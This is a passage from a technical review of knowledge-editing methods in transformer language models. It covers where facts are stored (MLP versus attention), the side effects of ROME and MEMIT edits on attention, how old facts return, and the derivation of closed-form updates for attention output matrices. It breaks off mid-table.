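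Studies that use facts or documents found similar results. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) trained adapters in Llama-3.2-1B on Wikipedia text, again with equal parameter budgets. They tested whether the model preferred a true sentence to a similar false one. One pair differed on whether a fungus grows as far north as Alaska or only in the southern United States. MLP adapters consistently scored higher than attention adapters. The test measures only a preference between two sentences, and Zibakhsh and colleagues don't claim that the result holds for other models. Adapters on attention alone also did worse than adapters on MLPs in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), which Tan and colleagues cite, and in every setting tested in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026).

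Another comparison comes closer to a joint edit because it keeps the MLP adapters and adds attention adapters to them. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) trained adapters on documents and then asked questions without showing the documents. The extra attention parameters brought no consistent benefit. On questions about stories, MLP adapters alone scored 0.207 and MLP and attention adapters together scored 0.208, where the score measures how much an answer overlaps with the reference answer. On questions about medical records, MLP adapters alone scored 0.231 and the combination scored 0.221.

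A layer's depth can matter as much as whether a block is attention or MLP. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) used adapters in different quarters of Llama-3.1-8B's layers to teach it invented facts.

| Layers with adapters | Accuracy on direct and reworded questions | Accuracy on questions that extend the fact |
|---|---|---|
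| Early quarter | 32.4% | 20.4% |
| Late quarter | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| All layers | 89.6% | 82.0% |

On the second measure, late adapters beat early ones in all five models tested. But *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* generally found that early layers learned more than late ones, so the best depth probably depends on the task. A fair comparison of attention and MLP adapters should therefore place both in the same layers.

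### What carries over to a pretrained model

The adapter results are weak evidence about where a model keeps the facts from its original training. Tan and colleagues repeated their comparison on a model with random weights, training only the adapter and the overall scale of the output. The MLP adapter still stored about 30% more than the attention adapter after 64K steps, even though the frozen model contained no facts. Most of the MLP's advantage on the random model must therefore come from the architecture and the training method. The gap was 65% on the pretrained model, so pretraining may make attention harder to adapt.

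An adapter can also affect predictions through parts of the model it isn't attached to. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026), all the adapters were on query, key and value matrices, yet MLP blocks accounted for 58.4% of the measured effect on predictions. The adapters changed attention's output, which later MLPs then transformed. That study didn't test factual recall, but a large MLP effect in a tracing experiment could likewise come from MLPs transforming attention's output.

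Storage limits suggest indirectly that attention holds some facts. None of Allen-Zhu and Li's standard GPT-2 models stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter. If a GPT-2 layer stored 2 bits per parameter and kept all of them in its MLP, which has two-thirds of the layer's parameters, the MLP would have to hold 3 bits per parameter. So either MLP weights can store more bits per parameter than any of the whole models did, or attention stores some of the information.

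This argument applies only to models near their storage capacity, and it isn't clear that ordinary models are. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. A model with spare capacity could keep nearly all its facts in MLPs.

The differences in learning speed suggest that how much of a fact attention stores depends on how common the fact is. MLPs probably learn most facts first, including rare ones, while attention would need many more examples. This fits the evidence from weights, which is strongest for capitals of countries and weak for most other relations. This explanation is a guess, because models without MLPs may learn differently from models that have them. Researchers could check it by training an ordinary model on invented facts that appear at different frequencies,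 then testing the OV matrices for the facts in each frequency group.

A more direct test of where a model stores a single fact, such as the location of the Space Needle, would exchange weights between two versions of the model. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) describes this design for small transformers. The researchers train a model on one set of sequences, then on a second set until it forgets the first. They then combine the MLP weights from before the switch to the second set with the attention weights from after it. If the hybrid recalls the first set better than chance, the old MLP weights must hold information about that set.

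Pythia's developers published hundreds of checkpoints from its training, so researchers could try something similar with a real fact. They would combine the MLP weights from a checkpoint that recalls the fact with the attention weights from an earlier one that doesn't, and then do the reverse. If only one of the two hybrids recalled the fact, that would be good evidence about which weights had learned it. If neither did, the weights might be incompatible, so the two checkpoints should be as close together in training as possible.

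## What an MLP-only edit does to attention

ROME and MEMIT leave every attention matrix unchanged, but they change the vectors that later attention heads take as input. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 trace this effect in edited models. Two of them also find that the old fact can come back, possibly because it remains in attention layers or in MLP layers that the editor didn't change.

### From the edited matrix to the later heads

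Suppose that ROME moves the Space Needle to Paris by editing layer 17 of GPT-2 XL. Whenever the name appears, the edited matrix adds an extra vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at "le". A later head at "of" then reads $x+\delta$ there instead of $x$. Leaving aside normalization and the layers in between, the head's score for "le" and its output from "le" become

$$s' = s + \frac{q^\top W_K\,\delta}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad o' = A'\,W_O W_V\,(x+\delta)$$

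where $q$ is the query at "of" and $A'$ is the share of its attention that the head now gives to "le". These shares make up the head's attention pattern, which changes with every prompt, unlike the trained matrices. If the share was 0.30 and the score rises by 2, the share becomes 0.76. The head also passes on more of "Paris", because $\delta$ contains it. An edit can therefore change where a head attends and what it writes without touching its matrices.

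Normalization weakens the old information further. Each block rescales the stream to a standard size before reading it, so adding a large $\delta$ makes everything else smaller after rescaling. Suppose the vector at "le" has length 10 and a component of 3 towards Seattle. If the edit adds a vector of length 30 at right angles to it, Seattle's share of the rescaled vector falls from 0.30 to 0.09.

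But the edit doesn't remove what earlier layers wrote. If the MLPs in layers 0 to 16 have already added information about Seattle at "le", it stays in the sum unless $\delta$ happens to cancel it. ROME searches for a vector that makes the model predict Paris, and the vector can do that by outweighing the information about Seattle without cancelling it.

### Excessive attention to the edited subject

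Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, tested edited models on prompts that mention the edited subject but ask about something else. They edited 1,683 facts in GPT-J, one at a time, for example changing the Eiffel Tower's location to New York. The scores below are the share of tests in which the right answer was more probable than the edited one.

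| Test prompt | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Louvre Museum is located in" | 82.4% | 79.5% | 82.5% |
| "The color of Eiffel Tower is" | 79.7% | 11.9% | 17.4% |
| "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in" | 62.0% | 30.4% | 30.6% |

The first row is the usual locality test, which misses the damage because its prompt doesn't mention the edited subject. On prompts like the one in the second row, a model edited with ROME gave the edited answer an average probability of 48.4% and the correct answer 3.3%.

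Wang and colleagues suspected that attention heads were attending too much to the edited subject. They found that the more the last token's attention pattern changed, the more probable the wrong answer became (correlations of 0.49 and 0.62 on the two kinds of prompt). Large changes in single heads predicted errors better than the total change across all heads.

To test for a causal effect, they recorded the unedited model's attention patterns and imposed them on ten consecutive layers of the edited model. They left the edited vector at the subject in place, so only the pattern changed. The wrong answer's probability fell by 54.0% on one kind of prompt and 89.6% on the other. This is good evidence that the changed pattern causes much of the damage to other facts.

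In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that ROME and MEMIT edits succeed through excessive attention, which keeps later layers from retrieving the original fact. As evidence, they measured how much each block adds to the answer's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution rose about 35-fold, from 0.13 to 4.55, and later attention blocks also contributed much more. In Llama-3.2-3B, the edited layer's contribution grew only modestly, but attention contributions rose sharply in layers 19 to 21. Contributions from later MLPs changed less in both models.

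These attribution measurements don't show that heads attend more to the subject. A head that gives "le" the same share of its attention as before will still add more to the score for "Paris" if the vector at "le" now contains more of "Paris". Distinguishing a change in attention from a change in the vector would require intervening on the attention pattern, as Wang and colleagues did.

Another result by Wang and colleagues counts against the stronger claim. They added a penalty during editing that keeps the most affected heads close to their original attention patterns. Scores on the two kinds of prompt improved by up to 130.9% and 295.8%, while edit success fell by only 0.19%. So most of the excess attention in those heads seems unnecessary for the edit. But the penalty applies only to some heads, and the others may still attend to the subject more than before.

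### One mask that reverses many edits

Holmov and colleagues also tested whether different edits depend on the same weights. They trained a mask $K$, a matrix of zeros and ones with the same shape as the edited matrix. Where the mask has a zero, it deletes the weight at that position. They trained one mask on 3,000 ROME edits:

1. They made each edit separately and saved the edited matrix $\hat W_i$.
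2. For each training example, they loaded the matching $\hat W_i$ and multiplied it by $K$, entry by entry.
3. They adjusted only $K$, using the same mask for every edit.

The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{KL} + \max(0,\ \mathcal{L}_{sparsity} - 0.10) + \max\Big(0,\ 3 - \log\frac{P(\text{old})}{P(\text{new})}\Big)$$

The first part keeps the model's predictions close to the unedited model's. The second applies when the mask deletes more than 10% of the weights, and the third applies until the old answer is about 20 times as probable as the new one.

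For MEMIT, they wrote 1,000 facts at once and masked only one of the edited layers. They tested the masks on edits not used in training, and counted an edit as reversed if the old answer became more probable than the new one.

| Editor | Model | Weights deleted in the masked layer | Unseen edits reversed | Top prediction matches the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
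| ROME | Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The unseen edits in the table involve the same ten relations as the training edits. On ten new relations, the ROME mask reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL but only 59% in Llama-3.2-3B.

The mask also has side effects, which Holmov and colleagues measured with perplexity (higher values mean the model predicts ordinary text less well). In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. In Llama-3.2-3B, the mask raised perplexity more than the edit did. The edit raised it from 9.46 to 9.59, and the mask raised it further to 10.14.

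Some recovery of the old fact is unsurprising, because ROME adds an update to the original matrix and leaves every other layer alone, so subtracting the update always restores the original model. It is more interesting that one set of positions works for thousands of unrelated edits. The updates may have something in common partly because ROME calculates them all with the same formula.

It is less clear how the mask works. In GPT-2 XL, the average size of the update at the masked positions was only a tenth of the average over the whole matrix, so the mask doesn't simply delete the largest changes. It also deletes the original weights at those positions. Restoring those weights instead would show whether undoing the update there is enough to reverse the edit. Holmov and colleagues compared deletion with restoration for simpler pruning rules. When they selected the largest weights of the edited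 matrix, deleting them reversed far more edits than restoring their original values. For the trained mask, they report only deletion. The mask may therefore work partly by weakening the edited layer enough for other layers to supply the old answer.

Holmov and colleagues then kept the mask active while ROME made new edits, and ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the masked weights. The experiment is an intervention, but the conclusion is too strong because more than a third of the edits still worked. ROME's formula may also have written to positions that the mask then deleted, and an editor designed to use only the remaining 90% of the weights might do much better. Comparing the trained mask with a random mask of the same size would also help test the conclusion.

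The mask reduces the attention contributions in later layers, which Holmov and colleagues take as further evidence for their account. But deleting the signal at its source would reduce those contributions whether excessive attention caused the edit to succeed or was only a result of the edited vector.

They also argue that edits fail to carry over to related facts because they suppress the old fact without overwriting it. Some of these failures have a simpler explanation. The edited matrix responds to the memory key at the end of the subject's name, and questions that reach the subject indirectly don't contain the name. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) asked edited models such questions in *The Anatomy of an Edit*. After an edit to Prince's sibling, for example, they asked for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records. ROME scored 0% on these questions in GPT-2 XL and 4% in Llama-2-7B.

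### How the new answer reaches the end of the prompt

Cao and colleagues also studied which blocks produce the new answer. They used two test sets of 120 edits each, and for each editing method they analysed about 50 edits that succeeded and 50 that failed. They applied Yu and Ananiadou's measure to whole blocks, where $c$ is what a block adds to the residual stream $h$ at the last token, and compared the scores for each answer $y$ before and after the edit:

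$$C(y) = \log p(y \mid h + c) - \log p(y \mid h), \qquad \Delta C(y) = C_{edited}(y) - C_{unedited}(y)$$

In both GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, attention in middle and late layers contributed most of the increase for the new answer. MLPs added little in GPT-2 XL and somewhat more in Llama-2-7B. Attention and MLPs both lowered the old answer.

This is again an attribution result, and we would expect most of it from the architecture. ROME and MEMIT write the new answer at the subject, and only attention can bring it from there to the last token. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt with 16 examples. The pattern therefore shows how an answer moves through the model, whether it comes from edited weights or from the prompt.

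The attribution results guided the design of MEGA, a method that changes activations instead of weights. It learns a linear map from activations that lead to the old answer to activations that lead to the new one, both taken at the last token of each prompt, and applies this map while the model runs. The experiments steered activations at three different points in layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL and layers 13 to 31 of Llama-2-7B. Each cell gives edit success, then success on reworded prompts.

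| What they steered | GPT-2 XL | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 98.3%, 79.2% | 94.2%, 82.5% |
| Residual stream just after attention | 99.2%, 92.5% | 99.2%, 91.3% |
| MLP outputs | 3.3%, 2.5% | 0.0%, 0.8% |

Cao and colleagues recommend the version in the second row, but it compares poorly with the third row because the stream after attention also contains everything that earlier MLPs have added. The first row is a fairer comparison, and attention still does far better than MLPs there.

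Success also depended on which layers were steered. Steering attention outputs in layers 20 to 36 of GPT-2 XL worked for about 86% of edits, compared with under 1% in layers 0 to 16 and just over 20% in layers 31 to 47. Steering any single layer tested had almost no effect, so the new answer probably arrives over many layers.

The steering interventions show that changing attention outputs can produce the new answer. MLP changes can also produce it, since ROME changes a single MLP matrix and succeeded on every edit in the CounterFact set in both models. The results probably differ because the two methods act at different token positions. ROME writes at the subject, and later heads carry the result forward, whereas MEGA learns its map at the last token, where the MLP outputs may differ little between the old and new answers.

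MLPs near the end of the prompt do respond to the answer once it reaches them. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) used MEMIT edits to look for components related to a fact in Gemma-2-2B. They replaced the model's MLPs with a transcoder, a separately trained approximation made of many features that each respond to a narrow range of texts. They compared which features were active before and after an edit to layers 3 to 10.

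After a MEMIT edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, new features appeared at the end of the subject's name in layers 7 to 10, where MEMIT writes. At the last token, features related to Rome replaced features related to Paris, mostly in layers 15 to 25. One of the lost features responds to text about the Louvre, and one of the new ones to text about Romulus and Remus. MEMIT didn't edit these late layers, so their MLPs must be responding to different input. The features also respond to Paris or Rome in texts unrelated to the Eiffel Tower, so they probably recognize a city that has already reached the last token and don't store the tower's location.

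Friedman and Song tested the features by changing them in the unedited model, over 24 edits. Suppressing the top 5% of the features that had disappeared lowered the old answer's score by 42.4. Suppressing the same number of features chosen by their overall influence on the answer lowered it by 41.3, so comparing the model before and after an edit added little. The comparison helped more for the new answer. Changing features chosen this way raised its score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the most influential features.

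Raw differences between the original and edited models are nearly useless for locating a fact. Over 500 edits, 94.4% of the features in the edited model's graph counted as new. That share fell to 14.0% when Friedman and Song kept only features that changed more on prompts about the edited fact than on prompts about unedited facts. The transcoder was also trained on the original model, so it fits the edited model less well on prompts about the new fact.

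A few features changed in about half of 25 unrelated edits. One of these, at the end of the subject's name in an edited layer, has no recognizable connection to any of the facts. Friedman and Song suggest that it tracks the act of editing. This gives some independent support to Holmov and colleagues' finding that different edits share a component.

### Prompts that bring back the old answer

An edited model can also return to the old answer without any change to its weights. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, edited facts in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models and put one of three kinds of text before the question:

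- a short Wikipedia summary about the old answer
- the old answer repeated many times, such as "Apple" before a question about Tim Cook's employer
- a question containing the old answer, such as "Was Internet Explorer 10 created by Microsoft?"

In Llama-3-8B, models edited with ROME returned to the old answer in 55%, 62% and 38% of cases, respectively. Models edited with AlphaEdit, a later editor of the same family, did so more often in the first two (73% and 68%). Both editors had an edit success of 100% on ordinary prompts. These rates don't describe typical edits, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or a third method had already returned to the old answer.

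To find the cause, they projected each block's input and output at the last token onto the vocabulary. In some late attention layers, the old answer was much more probable in the output than in the input, while MLPs lowered its probability. They then zeroed the heads whose outputs most favoured the old answer and measured the average probabilities of the old and new answers.

| Model and editor | Old answer | New answer |
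|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ROME | 57.2% → 35.6% | 16.5% → 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 57.8% → 36.5% | 11.8% → 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 57.5% → 32.4% | 12.2% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ROME | 55.7% → 40.0% | 14.0% → 21.4% |

This intervention shows that late heads help restore the old answer, but even without those heads, the old answer remained more probable than the new one on average.

Xie and colleagues conclude that the heads' output matrices contain the original knowledge. As evidence, they split each head's slice of $W_O$ into singular vectors $u_i$, which are separate directions in which the head can write. The head's output is then

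$$W_O^h\,x = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^\top x)\,u_i$$

where $x$ is the head's input at $W_O$, and $\sigma_i$ and $v_i$ come from the same decomposition. They selected the 5% of directions that contributed most to the old answer. In one head of Llama-3-8B, the combined output of these directions had the old answer among its top five words in 64% of cases, and the new answer in 5%. Deleting the top 10% of directions lowered the old answer's average probability from 61.4% to 48.6%.

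However, how much a head writes in each direction depends on its input, through $v_i^\top x$. A head that copies "Apple" from the prompt also needs a direction that produces "Apple", even if its matrix does not link Tim Cook to the company. The example prompts for all three kinds of text contain the old answer, so copying could explain much of the result. The experiments on conflicting prompts showed that some late heads copy in this way.

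A simple control would be to repeat a third answer, such as "Google", before the question about Tim Cook. If the edited model produced "Google" about as often as it had produced "Apple", the heads would mostly be copying. If it rarely produced "Google", something in the weights must still favour Apple.

This objection applies less to some of the other results. Xie and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B to stop answering questions about certain topics, then searched automatically for suffixes that made it answer again. These suffixes don't have to contain the answer. Late heads were again active, and deleting their top 10% of directions lowered the old answer's probability from 54.0% to 29.0%. But the training was not an MLP-only edit, so we can't infer from this result what remains in a model after ROME or MEMIT.

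Cao and colleagues tested edited models with a prompt that states the new answer, casts doubt on it and asks the model to think again, without naming the old answer. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL kept the new answer in 36% of cases and Llama-2-7B in 3%. These edits are fragile, but the scores don't measure how often the models returned to the old answer.

### Attention weights or unedited MLPs?

None of these results shows whether the old fact survives in attention weights or in unedited MLPs. The trained mask comes closest to showing that a fact survives somewhere in the weights, because its test prompts don't supply the old answer. But the mask leaves the attention matrices and the other MLP layers intact, so the old answer could come from either, and the remaining 90% of the edited matrix could also contribute.

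Xie and colleagues intervened on attention directly by zeroing late heads, but this removes both what the heads pass on from MLPs or the prompt and anything stored in their own matrices, so it can't separate the two. The features in *Circuit-Diff* represent only MLPs, so they can't reveal a fact stored in attention weights. The steering and attention-pattern experiments concern how the new answer spreads through the model, not where the old one survives.

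For most facts, the unedited MLPs seem more likely than attention heads to store the original answer. ROME leaves 47 of GPT-2 XL's 48 MLP layers unchanged, and Geva and colleagues found that heads extract far fewer answers from a subject's vector before MLPs have added information to it. Late heads could then recover Seattle from what the unedited MLPs added at the token "le", without storing it themselves.

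Capitals are an exception. Elhelo and Geva found heads whose OV matrices turn the vector for a country into its capital. An MLP edit in a middle layer can't change those matrices or the country's embedding, so the link survives the edit. We don't know whether the old capital comes back because of this link.

If attention weights help to restore old facts, a mask like the one Holmov and colleagues trained should reverse more edits to capitals than edits to facts that no head's OV matrix contains. GPT-2 XL would suit a test of this, because its best head finds nearly every capital. But reversal rates for individual relations in that model ranged only from about 75% to 90%, which leaves little room for a large effect. The two groups of facts would also need similar probabilities before the edit, since well-known facts probably have more support in the unedited MLPs.

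A more direct test would edit all the MLP layers and explicitly penalize any trace of the old answer at the subject. If the model still gave the old answer on prompts that don't mention that answer, attention weights would be the most likely source. Xie and colleagues suggest changing the weights of late attention layers to stop old answers from returning, which a joint edit could do. That might work wherever the fact is stored, because the heads in those layers carry the old answer to the end of the prompt.

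## Writing a fact into attention weights

After an MLP-only edit, late attention heads can still bring back the old answer, so it may help to write the new fact into attention weights as well. The first step is to choose which attention matrix to change, because the matrices have different functions.

### Choosing a matrix

If an edit changes only the query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the head still writes a weighted average of the same vectors, but with different attention weights. If no position in "The Space Needle is in the city of" gives the head anything that points towards Paris, no set of attention weights can make the head write Paris, although the new pattern might still help a later layer do so.

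Editing the value matrix $W_V$ or the output matrix $W_O$ changes what the head writes to the residual stream. $W_V$ is awkward to edit because its output passes through $W_O$. In GPT-2 XL, a head's value vectors have only 64 entries, so an edit to one head's $W_V$ can change the head's output only within a small subspace of the 1,600-dimensional residual stream. In models with grouped-query attention, the edit would also change every other head that shares the value matrix.

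Closed-form methods edit $W_O$ because it is applied last in the attention block, as a linear map. It multiplies the vector of joined head outputs, $z$, to give the block's output, $a = W_O z$. We can therefore pick a target $a$ at some position and solve for a matrix that produces it, with $z$ as the memory key and $a$ as the memory value. Editing $W_Q$ or $W_K$ changes scores inside the softmax, so the same formula doesn't apply and the edit usually requires training by gradient descent.

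$W_O$ is a smaller table than the MLP's $W_{out}$. In GPT-2 XL, its memory keys have 1,600 entries, compared with 6,400 for $W_{out}$. This leaves fewer directions for storing a new fact without disturbing the old ones, so edits to $W_O$ will probably interfere with each other after fewer edits.

### The update for one fact

Let $W$ be the matrix before the edit, $k$ the memory key and $v$ the target output. The matrix maps $k$ to $Wk$, so the missing output is $r = v - Wk$. The edit must add a matrix $\Delta$ such that $\Delta k = r$.

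Many matrices satisfy this equation, so Meng and colleagues choose the one that disturbs the existing memory entries least. Let the columns of $K$ be the memory keys to protect, let $V$ hold their outputs, and let $C = KK^\top$.

1. Assume that $W$ already fits the old pairs as well as any matrix can in the least-squares sense, which means that $WC = VK^\top$.
2. Adding $\Delta$ then raises the squared error on the old pairs by exactly $\|\Delta K\|^2 = \text{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^\top)$. The cross term vanishes because of step 1.
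3. Minimize this increase subject to $\Delta k = r$. With a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\mu$, the minimum satisfies $\Delta C = \mu k^\top$, so $\Delta = \mu\,(C^{-1}k)^\top$.
4. Multiply both sides by $k$ and use $\Delta k = r$ to get $\mu = r / (k^\top C^{-1} k)$.

The update is therefore

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

The column $r$ determines what the edit writes, and the row $(C^{-1}k)^\top$ determines which inputs trigger it. The assumption in step 1 is weak, because the editor can take $V$ to be whatever the matrix outputs now. The formula therefore protects the matrix's current behaviour whether or not the matrix stores facts.

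The memory keys that matter are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample. They run Wikipedia articles through the model and collect 100,000 MLP keys from all kinds of tokens, not just subjects' names. An editor would collect concatenated head outputs for $W_O$ in the same way.

Suppose that memory keys have only two entries, with

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

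The old keys lie more along the first direction than the second. Here $C^{-1}k = (0.25, 1)$ and $k^\top C^{-1}k = 1.25$, so $\Delta = r\,(0.2, 0.8)$. The edit acts mostly along the second direction, where it changes the outputs for the old keys less.

For $k$ itself, the edit adds exactly $r$, since $0.2 + 0.8 = 1$. But if rewording the prompt changes the key to $(1, 0)$, the edit adds only $0.2r$. If adding $r$ changes the answer from Seattle to Paris, adding a fifth of it may well leave the answer as Seattle.

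An editor could also try to cover the rewording. The next table compares the options, assuming both keys need the same $r$. Disturbance is $\|\Delta K\|^2$ in units of $\|r\|^2$.

| Requirement | $\Delta$ | Added for (1, 1) | Added for (1, 0) | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact for (1, 1), ignoring $C$ | $r\,(0.5, 0.5)$ | $r$ | $0.5r$ | 1.25 |
| Exact for (1, 1), protecting old keys | $r\,(0.2, 0.8)$ | $r$ | $0.2r$ | 0.80 |
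| Exact for the average of the two keys | $r\,(0.5, 1)$ | $1.5r$ | $0.5r$ | 2.00 |
| Exact for both keys | $r\,(1, 0)$ | $r$ | $r$ | 4.00 |

Protecting the old keys makes the edit less robust to rewording, and making the edit fully robust disturbs the old entries five times as much. In this example, improving generalization reduces locality because the two wordings share only the direction that the old facts use most.

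### Many facts at once

For a batch of new facts, let the columns of $K_1$ be their memory keys and the columns of $R$ their missing outputs. MEMIT doesn't require every new pair to be exact. It minimizes the disturbance to old pairs plus the error on new ones:

$$\|\Delta K_0\|^2 + \|\Delta K_1 - R\|^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

where $C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$ and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect the old pairs.

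With the single key from the example and $C_0 = \text{diag}(4, 1)$, this gives $\Delta = r\,(0.11, 0.44)$, which produces only 56% of $r$ even for the original wording. A larger $\lambda$ would reduce that share. Multiplying $C$ by a constant changes nothing in the single-fact formula, so $\lambda$ is a new setting to tune. Editing $W_O$ requires a separate estimate of $C_0$ for that matrix and perhaps a separate $\lambda$.

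### How much the memory key depends on the prompt

The memory key for $W_O$ at position $i$ joins the outputs of all heads:

$$z_i = \Big[\ \sum_{j \le i} A^{(1)}_{ij} W_V^{(1)} x_j\ ;\ \dots\ ;\ \sum_{j \le i} A^{(H)}_{ij} W_V^{(H)} x_j\ \Big]$$

Each part is an average over the current position and all earlier ones. The key at "of" therefore depends on the whole prompt, while the key at "le" depends only on the name and any text before it. Changing "The Space Needle is in the city of" to "The Space Needle stands in" leaves the key at "le" unchanged, but adding a sentence before the name changes it.

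MLP keys also vary with context, because earlier attention steps have added information to the MLP's input vector. ROME deals with this by averaging the key over 20 random prefixes, half of them five tokens long and half ten. Without prefixes, its overall score on CounterFact (the harmonic mean of edit success, generalization and locality) fell from 89.2 to 86.1. Adding ten 50-token prefixes raised the score only from 89.2 to 89.3, so a modest amount of averaging seems to be enough for MLP keys.

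The keys for $W_O$ probably vary more across prefixes than the MLP's keys do. The MLP at "le" reads a vector that includes the token's own embedding, which is the same in any context, while a head's output at "le" has no such fixed part. If a new sentence before the name receives half of the head's attention, half of the average comes from that sentence. Averaging over prefixes could then yield a key that matches no real prompt well, like the average in the table, which gives $1.5r$ for one wording and $0.5r$ for the other. Measuring how similar each kind of key stays across prefixes would show how serious this problem is.

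The token position where an editor takes the key matters, as well as the kind of block it edits. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced RETS, which edits an MLP matrix in layer 36 of GPT-2 XL and changes no attention weights. RETS takes the memory key at the last token of the relation, which is "of" in the Space Needle prompt. By then, attention has brought in information about the subject, so the MLP key reflects both the subject and the relation.

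They wanted to stop an edit to one fact from changing other facts about the same subject. When ROME edited GPT-2 XL to make Chinese Lionel Messi's native language, it also changed his club from FC Barcelona to Shanghai Shenhua. ROME takes its key at the end of his name, where the key is the same whatever follows it in the prompt, so the edit can affect the answer to any question about him. They measured this by prompting edited models for other facts about the same subject and counting how often the right answer was more probable than the newly inserted object.

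| Model and editor | Generalization | Other subjects, same relation | Same subject, other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96.4% | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS | 71.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, ROME | 93.4% | 77.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, RETS | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.1% |

RETS protects the subject's other facts much better but generalizes worse, as expected when the key depends on the whole prompt. It also makes generated text less fluent. An edit to $W_O$ at the last token would probably involve the same trade-off.

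The choice of protected keys also mattered in this experiment. RETS adds to $C$ the keys from prompts that ask about the same relation for other subjects. Without them, the share of other subjects that kept their own answers in GPT-2 XL fell from 68.6% to 35.1%. Keys at the end of the prompt share much of their content with the keys for other subjects, so an average over Wikipedia text doesn't protect those keys enough. An edit to $W_O$ at "of" should probably also protect keys from prompts about other landmarks.

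### An early test with fine-tuning

In an appendix to the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues describe an attention-editing method called AttnEdit. It fine-tunes the query, key and value matrices of all heads in layer 33 of GPT-2 XL, near the layer where attention had its largest effect in their causal traces. It leaves the output matrix $W_O$ unchanged and limits the change in each weight to 0.001.

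After an edit to its attention weights that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model completed the original prompt as intended. But when asked what the Eiffel Tower was, it described the tower as a symbol of France and mentioned Paris. A model edited with ROME called the tower the symbol of Rome and placed it opposite St. Peter's Basilica. Meng and colleagues conclude that middle MLPs recall facts, while late attention helps choose the next words.

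The two methods differ in too many ways for this comparison to support that conclusion. ROME uses a closed-form update to an MLP in layer 18 and writes at the end of the subject's name. AttnEdit uses gradient descent in layer 33 and omits the one attention matrix that the closed-form update suits. Limits on weight changes can also harm generalization in MLPs. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned an MLP layer in GPT-2 XL with a similar limit, edit success was 99.1% but generalization was only 48.7%. AttnEdit may therefore have failed on rewordings because of how it trained the weights rather than because they were attention weights.

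### PMET optimizes attention but edits MLPs

PMET takes attention into account but edits only MLP weights. MEMIT searches for a change to the hidden state after a whole layer, then edits the MLPs to produce all of it. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PMET*, point out that the hidden state also contains attention's contribution, so MEMIT makes the MLPs produce information that should come from attention. Searching over the MLP output alone sometimes failed to reach the new answer, so PMET searches for changes to both outputs, $\delta^a$ for attention and $\delta^m$ for the MLP, then discards $\delta^a$ and writes $\delta^m$ into the MLP weights.

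To justify leaving attention weights unchanged, PMET compares each block's input and output at the last token in GPT-J, over 1,209 factual statements. After about layer 15, the similarity between input and output levelled off for MLP blocks but kept changing for attention blocks. PMET infers that attention holds general patterns for extracting knowledge, plus a small number of facts. The measurement can't establish this, because the similarity could also keep changing if attention weights held many facts and different layers contributed different ones.

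After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, PMET generalized better than MEMIT (92.8% against 88.6%) but had lower locality (71.4% against 73.7%). Nearly all of the lead in generalization depends on optimizing the attention output, since PMET scored only 89.0% without $\delta^a$. But removing $\delta^a$ raised generalization by 0.5 points after both 1,000 and 5,623 edits.

The way PMET spreads the missing output over layers has a larger effect. PMET divides it by the square root of the number of layers left to edit, whereas MEMIT divides it by the number itself. With six layers left, the first gets 41% of the missing output under PMET's rule and 17% under MEMIT's. When PMET used MEMIT's rule for 10,000 edits, generalization fell from 92.8% to 78.4% and locality rose from 71.4% to 77.3%.

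In one of PMET's ablations, Li and colleagues edited attention weights as well as the usual MLP weights. They kept $\delta^a$ and wrote it into $W_O$ with the batch formula. The memory key was the concatenated outputs of the attention heads at the last subject token, averaged over prefixes.

| Edits to GPT-J | Generalization, MLP only | With $W_O$ | Locality, MLP only | With $W_O$ |
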